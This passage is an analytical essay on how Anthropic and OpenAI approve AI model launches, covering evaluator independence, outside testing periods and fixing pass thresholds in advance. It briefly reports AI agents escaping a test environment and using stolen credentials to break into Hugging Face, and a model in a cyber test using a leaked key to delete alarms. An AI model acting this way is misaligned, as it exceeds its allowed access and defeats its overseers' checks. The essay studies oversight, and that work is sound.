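In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to sell. It also disclosed a serious lapse, in which its filters against help with biological weapons were off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months ending in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who regularly reviews such documents, considered the report moderately good news because Anthropic had volunteered much that it could have withheld, though he had to presume that it had not left out the worst.

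The lapse also shows a weakness of periodic approval. Anyone at Anthropic who approved a release during those eleven months believing that the filters covered all use was relying on a safeguard that was partly switched off. The August report could inform only later decisions.

### How Anthropic approves a single launch

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each launch, so it needs another way to approve a new model. Mythos 5 went to its first customers in June 2026, about two months before the company published the *Risk Report* (2026) that assesses it.

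The policy partly fills this gap by making the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving "relevant" decisions on development and release, based on the company's risk assessments. It does not define which decisions are relevant or give the chief executive an explicit role in individual launches, although a major launch seems very unlikely to go ahead against the chief executive's wishes.

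Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that an unreleased model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. The policy requires internal criticism and joint approval for Risk Reports, but does not explicitly extend these requirements to the shorter analyses.

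Suppose the fictional model M is ready for launch two months after one Risk Report and three months before the next. The officer could approve M based on the last report if it is only slightly better than the models already on sale, but Anthropic has to publish a new analysis if M is significantly more capable. Whether a new analysis is required therefore depends on how "significantly" is interpreted, and the officer who approves the launch also makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

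Developers describe a new model and its test results in a document called a system card, which contains some of the judgements behind the launch. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It admitted in the system card that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. When two careful people could read a result differently, the choice of approver may decide the outcome, so a company should name that person for each launch.

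If Anthropic starts using a significantly riskier model internally between two Risk Reports, it must describe in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. The August report also has a section on how the company reviews models before internal use.

Holding models back requires none of these steps. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit, which the company made clearer in April. It makes sense for a company to need fewer signatures to stop than to go ahead, because a needless delay is usually easier to correct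 than a dangerous release.

### When Anthropic's board and Trust must approve

In most cases the board and the Trust learn of an approved Risk Report but do not have to consent to it. Both must explicitly approve it if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a company's own models add relatively little danger given the danger that other companies' models already create.

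Suppose a new model could help criminals attack hospitals, but a rival already sells one that is just as useful to them. The developer might argue that withholding its model would protect nobody. That argument may be correct, but it also serves the developer's interests, and two companies could each cite the other's model to release something that neither would have defended on its own. Anthropic therefore has to support the argument with a comparison of its competitors' models and safeguards, an account of the benefits of continuing, and a record of what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Requiring approval from people who do not run the business adds a further test.

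OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument with different protections. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These limits are firmer than Anthropic's, but fewer people take part in the decision, and the framework doesn't require the board to approve it.

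Anthropic's policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major" role, which weakens the exception. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough may decide whether anyone else has to approve. The exception may also rarely apply, because a company that rates its risks as low, as Anthropic did for misalignment in August, has little need to argue that others are just as dangerous.

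The Trust has other powers short of a veto. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of outside reviewers. The company also briefs it regularly on training, test results and safeguards. A review can give the trustees a second opinion, but it may come well after the decision. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of the August report and was published on 20 October.

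### Who advises, who decides and who can reverse

The table compares the two companies' published rules. Anthropic has two columns because a Risk Report and a single launch follow different rules.

| Step | OpenAI, each covered release | Anthropic, Risk Report | Anthropic, single launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Staff whom the framework does not name | Internal experts | Policy names no one |
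| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal critics, and usually trusted outsiders, comment | Policy names no one |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions; chief executive's part not specified |
| Who learns of it | Board committee can demand reports; employees can request a summary | Board, Trust and staff, after approval | Trust, through regular briefings |
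| Whose consent is also needed | Nobody's | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Policy names no one |
| Who can reverse | Board | Policy names no one | Policy names no one |

OpenAI's release rules closely fit the common claim that safety bodies at AI companies advise but rarely decide. The Safety Advisory Group can determine that a model has crossed a threshold and that its safeguards are too weak, and the chief executive can still launch it. The claim fits Anthropic less well, because its Responsible Scaling Officer formally shares in the decision. Stelling and colleagues were unsure about the officer's role. For Risk Reports, version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy resolves that doubt by having the officer decide jointly with the chief executive, so someone else has to challenge the decision.

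Safety staff's influence depends on more than their formal power. An adviser without a veto can still be effective if overruling them would be embarrassing or would cause staff to resign, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. An officer with a veto, meanwhile, may never use it against the person who controls their career. A better test would be to record how often safety staff objected to a launch and what happened next. OpenAI commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so it should have most of the information needed.

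The other claim is that boards can act as a real check. OpenAI's board has the broader power on paper, since it can reverse any release decision whenever it thinks this necessary, but the framework doesn't guarantee that directors hear of a launch before it happens. In one situation, Anthropic needs approval from both its board and the Trust before it can go ahead, which gives them a stronger position. In other cases, the directors would have to rely on a board's general authority over executives. Anthropic's policy also requires the board's approval for changes to the policy itself, which gives directors some control over the rules even when they have none over a particular launch.

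So the rules support the claim that boards *can* check a release, more clearly at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It is harder to establish whether they do, because a board that never reverses a decision might be passive, or its executives might propose only what they expect it to accept. Directors also need enough information and time to disagree, and neither company's rules set a minimum period between telling the board and launching a model.

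OpenAI and Anthropic may not be typical of the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks in 2025 and found that nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, had promised little or nothing about a board risk committee. OpenAI's rule that directors can reverse a launch is therefore a poor guide to what other developers had promised at the time.

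## Separating evaluators from approvers

An approver who gains from a launch and also controls the tests can bias the outcome without lying. Every evaluation depends on choices with more than one defensible answer, such as which abilities to test, how long to test them and which results go on the first page. Suppose the head of product makes these choices for the fictional model M. He limits the attacks on M's filters to English because most customers write in English. He schedules testing for the last week before launch because engineers are still changing the model until then. His summary gives the average refusal rate over all topics because a single number is easier to read.

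Each reason is sensible and every sentence in the report is true, but the reader won't learn that nobody attacked the filters in another language, that the testers ran out of time for the laboratory tasks, or that M did much worse on one topic than on the rest. The head of product may not have intended any of this. People who want a particular answer tend to check unwelcome results for errors and accept welcome ones, usually while believing they are being fair. Even a careful reader can't easily correct for this bias, because a report seldom lists the tests that someone decided against.

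A company could solve the problem by giving the approval to someone who gains nothing from launches, or by removing the approver's control over the tests. At OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive makes or shares the most important decisions and is unlikely to be indifferent to a launch, which leaves the second option. For that to work, the people who choose the tests and write the report must not depend on anyone who gains from the launch, though they can work for the same company and don't need a veto. This independence is hard to achieve in a company where most of the staff own shares.

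### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems, software and hardware, divides independence into three kinds. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers wrote the standard for products such as control software, but the three kinds also apply well to AI models.

| Kind of independence | What it requires | How an AI developer could breach it |
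|---|---|---|
| Technical | The checkers did not build the system, and form their own understanding of it | The engineers who trained M's filter also design the attacks on it |
| Managerial | The checkers choose what to test, how and when, and report without needing the developers' permission | The head of research edits the evaluators' report before the approver sees it |
| Financial | Someone outside the development team controls the checkers' budget | The product team cuts the computing power for tests when a launch runs late |

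A team can have one kind of independence without the others. A university laboratory that tests M under a contract may be technically independent, yet rely on the developer for next year's contract. In-house evaluators may have a secure budget and still report to the person whose model they are testing. Calling an evaluation "independent" therefore gives a reader little information about it.

Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of relying on these models. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get something changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when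 they are separate from the developers and their pay doesn't reward approval. They need enough technical skill to find a model's faults, and enough authority and support from senior managers that people act on what they find.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative AI, so neither document covers how a bank should check a chatbot. The 2011 definition is still a good test of a safety team, because it covers failures that an organisation chart doesn't show. Under SR 11-7, separate reporting lines could support independence, but independence was to be judged by actions and outcomes. By the 2011 definition, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is stronger on influence than on incentives, since the leadership it advises also reappoints its members.

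### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the rocket boosters, where a rubber seal had failed to close properly in the cold. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that engineers had warned of this danger the evening before the launch.

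The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters. On a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster programme, Thiokol advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Marshall's managers disputed the data. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour to talk among themselves. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then decided, without the engineers who still objected, to recommend launch, and told NASA.

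The engineers lacked managerial independence. They could reach the people who decided on the launch only through managers who had other things to consider, and the NASA officials at the top of the chain never learned that Thiokol had first advised against launching. NASA's own safety staff at Marshall reported to the directorate that oversaw shuttle hardware development, and nobody invited them to the call. The engineers also lacked financial independence, because NASA was paying Thiokol for the boosters. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer".

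The engineers who objected were specialists in the joint that failed, and an outsider with no stake in the programme would probably have known less. The case is therefore poor evidence for moving evaluators far away from the product, but much better evidence for making sure their findings reach approvers. The commission drew a similar conclusion and recommended a NASA safety office whose head would report directly to the agency's administrator.

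A better route for engineers to raise concerns might not have prevented the Challenger disaster. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that both managers and engineers had come to accept damage to the seals as normal over several years of successful flights. An independent reviewer who applies the same lowered standard will approve the result too.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

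Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe. Boeing employees did much of the certification work, because US law allows the FAA to delegate checks to people paid by the manufacturer, who act on the regulator's behalf.

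The US House transport committee's investigation, published in September 2020, describes a case in which the arrangement failed. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and found the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several delegates knew of the simulator result, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who replied reported undue pressure.

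The delegates were not financially or managerially independent, because Boeing paid them and its managers supervised them. The FAA was separate from Boeing in both respects, but it lacked technical independence. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reported that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA had delegated so much that it no longer formed its own understanding of the system.

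Congress kept delegation when it changed the law in December 2020, but it gave the FAA a say in who serves as a delegate at large manufacturers and set penalties for supervisors who interfere with delegates' work. A frontier developer's in-house evaluators resemble Boeing's delegates in that the company pays them to look after other people's safety, but they have no comparable legal protection from interference by their managers.

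### OpenAI's safety staff in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams into the same part of the company as its research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to Wired reporting relayed in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

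The change weakened managerial independence. One person is now responsible both for researchers' progress in making models more capable and for the staff who look for reasons to hold a model back. Under the EU's code of practice, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research, so a company that follows the code's standard pattern would have to assign risk monitoring to someone else.

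It's harder to show that the change made any release less safe. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months later, so a company can evidently refuse a release under a joint structure. But that tells us little about the concerns that never got that far, which a shared manager is most likely to affect.

#### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He wrote in an essay in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being careful enough, and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

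Robinson mainly criticized the company's habit of releasing a model, watching for problems and then improving the protections. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026). He wanted frontier laboratories to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He did not think new rules and laws would be enough.

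Robinson's complaint is mostly about pace and culture, and reorganising the reporting lines would not resolve it. An evaluation team with a fully independent manager can still have only a week to test. But the backup systems he admires do need a kind of independence, since a second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. His testimony is valuable because he saw the preparation of a dozen launches from the inside, though it is still one former employee's judgement of a large company.

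#### Three dismissals

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A large group of the company's AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to break into the computers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

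OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company has not published what the three researchers did. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

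Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in their own posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, in person, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had read an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting, had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and had reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

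More details came out later in October. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), which relays The Wall Street Journal.

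Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute without the evidence from its investigation. Both accounts may be partly right. The three could have broken a rule about confidential information while doing work they believed their jobs required, especially since, by their account, the company was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. A company has to be able to dismiss safety staff who mishandle secrets, but even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues if they can't tell which conduct led to it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that this was already happening. An evaluator who doesn't know whether calling an outside tester could get her fired will probably make fewer calls.

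The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. This did not happen, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations whose staff would assess its models from inside the company.

### How long outside testers get

The time testers have with a model before it goes on sale is a simple measure of their managerial independence, because the developer decides both when they receive it and when sales begin. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers had published up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The table lists the main assessments since late 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies,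 and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's account, three weeks in METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
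| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI; US CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI; US CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. None of the assessments in the table lasted that long. The GPT-5 assessment came closest. METR received a first version of the model four weeks before the launch, but its own work took three weeks. Several of the tests predate the code, and the models come from only two developers.

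Many outside evaluations have no published duration, so the periods in the table may not be typical, and a tester who receives a model seven days before launch doesn't necessarily have seven days to work on it. In 2024, by contrast, outside specialists had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch, and Google gave testers a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". Still, the table shows that developers have launched several of their most capable models after giving a named outside tester about a week.

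A week is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to develop new ones or investigate a strange result. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and launched the model without the assessment.

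### The case for keeping evaluators close

Many people who build AI systems would reasonably object that separation deprives evaluators of useful knowledge. A distant evaluator may not know which version of the model matters, which tool it needs to show its full ability, or where the engineers already suspect a problem. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Thiokol's engineers understood the danger to Challenger because they worked on the joint every day. The FAA knew too little about MCAS because it was too far removed from the work.

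Integrated teams can also fix faults sooner. If an evaluator works with the people training M and notices in March that it has begun to cheat on its tests, the team can change the training that week. An evaluator who first sees the finished model in June can only report the problem. By then a repair is expensive, the launch date is near, and stopping takes more courage from everyone. A company that keeps all its evaluators separate from the training team until the end may therefore release a worse model, even if the final report on it is more candid.

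IEEE 1012 allows an arrangement called integrated verification, in which the checkers work alongside the developers so that the developers get findings quickly. The checkers lose some technical independence, because they begin to see the system as its builders do, but they keep a separate manager and budget. SR 11-7 similarly allowed developers to do part of the checking themselves, provided that an independent party critically reviewed the work.

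The objection is therefore more a reason to keep evaluators close to the researchers than a reason not to make them independent. A developer can have some evaluators work with the researchers throughout training, and have others confirm the important results on the final candidate. The second group needs good access and full notes from the first, but it should not answer to the same manager. This costs more than having one team, and skilled evaluators are scarce, so a small developer might reserve the second check for the few results on which the release depends.

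### Arrangements that protect evaluators

The obvious remedy for a shared manager is separate reporting lines. The head of evaluation can report to an executive who runs neither research nor product, such as a chief risk officer, while the evaluators still sit with the researchers. Who decides the head of evaluation's pay and promotion matters at least as much as who their formal manager is. If the head of research makes those decisions, a separate reporting line does not make evaluation independent of research.

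Direct access to the board gives evaluators a way around an executive who ignores them. OpenAI's new assessments include such a route. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its assessors can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. In-house evaluators need the same right, ideally through regular meetings with directors, because having to ask for a special meeting makes a dispute personal.

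A protected budget prevents delays from cutting testing short. It should cover staff, computing power and a minimum number of testing days that the product team cannot reduce. If engineers deliver M three weeks late, the launch then moves by three weeks unless the approver signs a decision to launch with less evidence. For outside testers, the source of the money also matters. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing power and supplies the equipment. This reduces the financial dependence but does not remove it, because an assessor who needs the developer's computers can do only as much as the developer provides for.

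A right to publish dissent protects against a summary that leaves out the bad news. Inside a company, evaluators who disagree with their own team's report can attach a minority opinion to it. Outside testers can ask for permission to describe what they were unable to check. Terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow OpenAI to ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the project (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). That is reasonable for a security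 flaw that criminals could exploit, provided the delay has a fixed end.

The pilots also show how much control a developer can keep over outside evaluators. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on its requests for further access, though Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and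 that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, since nobody had forced OpenAI to hold them, but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. Six weeks with a model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's own test records is far more access than most outside testers had before. But METR may set its own priorities only within the training run that OpenAI has selected, so it has considerable managerial independence over its methods and much less over what it evaluates.

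The most important gap is that Transluce's agreement gives it access to at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models but forbids it to publish any results about such models. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased work secret, but the ban means that Transluce cannot dissent publicly about these models. The board's committee is then the only reader outside management that can act on a bad result.

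None of these arrangements helps much if a manager can dismiss an evaluator without explanation. A company could require the board's safety committee to review the dismissal of any senior evaluator before it takes effect. If there is an urgent security threat, the company could end the evaluator's access at once and hold the review afterwards. It should also give the evaluator written reasons. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to take an even easier step and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such a statement would have helped whichever side was right about the dismissals, because OpenAI could have pointed to the rule the researchers broke, or the researchers could have shown that they had followed it.

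## Fixing thresholds before the results arrive

An honest report from independent evaluators has little value if someone can change the standard after reading it. Suppose the evaluators find that the fictional model M gives harmful answers slightly too often. Without suppressing the finding, a colleague can suggest that the company look at the average instead, leave out the prompts that timed out, or test again after a small repair. Each suggestion may be sensible, but once people know which choice would let M through, they can no longer choose fairly, for the same reason that the head of product can't fairly choose the tests.

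Writing down and dating the whole rule before the first result arrives helps prevent people from changing it to fit the results. A limit such as "2%" is only part of the rule, because several other choices can change the verdict just as easily.

### What to fix in advance

| What to fix | Example for model M | How a later change could rescue a failing model |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The share of prompts that draw a harmful answer, under a written definition | Narrow the definition of "harmful" |
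| Test set | Attack prompts that M's engineers have not seen | Drop a difficult topic as unrealistic |
| Method of drawing out the model's abilities | The testers' tools, time and number of attempts per prompt | Allow fewer attempts |
| Sample size | 400 prompts | Stop early, while the score looks good |
| Pass rule | The upper bound on the rate is below 2% | Use the plain average |
| Missing data | A prompt without a gradable answer counts as harmful | Leave those prompts out |
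| Retests | One test, with fresh prompts for any repaired version | Repeat the test until M passes |

These details matter in real evaluations too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the tests of a programming model that the company released in February 2026. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a biology threshold, since a model that refuses may still be able to answer. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or deflected 8.3% of the questions in one biology test. In a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, the model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts, so a model with only a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass more than half the time. The rule is reasonable for a capability test, because a real attacker can also try again.

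Another of these tests had 40 tasks, but OpenAI ran only 34 because of technical problems. The model scored 90% on those, so its score on all 40 could have been anywhere from about 77% to 92%.

OpenAI also had to decide how to count a solution it had not planned for. In one network scenario, the model set off alarms, then found a key that the test's designers had accidentally left in a log and used it to delete the alarms. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model could not finish the task, so OpenAI recorded the scenario as a failure. This lowered the model's total from 13 of 15 scenarios passed to 12. Either count is defensible, since real networks leak keys too. None of these choices affected the outcome, because OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity anyway, but any one of them could have changed the outcome for a model closer to the threshold.

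### Why model M fails with a rate of 1.25%

M passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its harmful-answer rate is below 2%. The evaluators run 400 prompts and get five harmful answers, a rate of 1.25%. This rate alone isn't enough for M to pass, because the 400 prompts are only a sample of what users might ask, and M's true rate may be higher.

The upper bound allows for luck. It is the true rate at which M would do this well, with five or fewer harmful answers, only 5% of the time. To find it, the evaluators solve this equation for the rate *p*, where C(400, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* prompts out of 400:

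Σ (from *i* = 0 to 5) C(400, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(400 − *i*) = 0.05

The bound is about 2.6%, so M does not meet the rule. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent of each other and resemble the attacks M will face. If the 400 prompts are small variations on 20 ideas, the bound understates the uncertainty.

M would pass if the company replaced the bound with the plain average, but this would make the test much easier to pass. With 400 prompts, the original rule allows at most three harmful answers, and a model whose true rate is exactly 2% would pass about 4% of the time. The average rule allows seven, and the same model would pass about 45% of the time.

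The product team can still fairly complain that the test was too small. If M's true rate is 1.25%, it had only about a one-in-four chance of passing. M failed because there was too little evidence to clear it, and the result doesn't show that its rate exceeds 2%. The company should have planned a larger test from the start. With 1,200 prompts, the same rule allows up to 15 harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 1.25% then has about a 57% chance of passing, while a model at the 2% limit still has less than a 5% chance.

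| Test | Harmful answers | Figure to compare with 2% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, upper bound | 5 | About 2.6% | Fail |
| 400 prompts, plain average adopted after the results | 5 | 1.25% | Pass, but only because the rule changed |
| 1,200 prompts planned in advance, upper bound | 15 | About 1.9% | Pass |

### Testing until the model passes

Repeating a test until the model passes has much the same effect as loosening the rule. Suppose a model is exactly at the 2% limit and has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. Its chance of passing at least one of *k* independent tests is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or 23% for five tests and 40% for ten. If the company reports only the last test, the approver sees the pass but not the failures before it.

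Most retests happen for innocent reasons, such as a server failure or the need to check whether a repaired filter works. A repaired model should be tested again, but even if ten repairs achieve nothing, a model at the limit still has a 40% chance of passing at least one of the retests. Evaluators should therefore count attempts across all repaired versions and report every one.

Adding prompts to a failed test is a milder form of the same thing. If the evaluators add 800 prompts to M's 400 only because M failed, a model at the limit has roughly a 6.5% chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of about 4%.

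A company that expects to need several tests can allow for them in advance. If it plans up to five and applies a 99% bound to each, a model at the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing at least one. Each test also needs new prompts, because engineers who have seen the old ones may fix the model's responses to those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

### Switched outcomes in clinical trials

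Medical researchers guard against this problem by registering the outcomes they will measure before a clinical trial starts. They normally also name a primary outcome, the main one for judging the treatment. If they measured 20 independent outcomes of a useless drug, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers who could choose the primary outcome afterwards could therefore often report an effect that isn't real.

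*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks to see whether it reported the outcomes its researchers had specified beforehand. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that called for a letter of correction. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them. The team sent 58 letters, of which the journals published 23, after a median delay of 99 days.

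These numbers don't show that the researchers meant to mislead, or how many of the trials' conclusions were wrong. Some of the discrepancies were probably due to carelessness. But the journals had endorsed guidelines against unexplained switching, and the researchers had put their plans on record. A written rule evidently does little unless someone compares the results with it. Outsiders can't make that comparison for an AI model if the developer publishes its results but no dated test plan.

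In October 2024, Anthropic made such a comparison for the first year of its own safety policy. It disclosed that it had replaced the tasks the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy. It believed the new tasks were better, and the policy was ambiguous about whether the change required an amendment. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic elicitation techniques out of others, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work.

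### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

In 2025 Anthropic's policy sorted its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, included a standard for protecting model weights from theft. Until 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. That day, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3.

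Anthropic explained its reasons in the policy's changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried that large numbers of people would gain access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters for everyone than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it worried that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

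Both arguments are coherent, but the first leaves out what a thief might do next. An employee who publishes the weights, or sells them to someone who does, also gives large numbers of people an unguarded model. The exclusion also covers the employees best placed to do this.

The dates show that Anthropic loosened the rule when a model that depended on it was almost ready, but they don't prove that the coming launch caused the change. A company about to apply a standard for the first time will naturally read it closely and notice its faults. Knowing whether Anthropic's security already met the old wording would settle most of the doubt, but the changelog doesn't record this.

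### Anthropic's research and weapons thresholds in 2026

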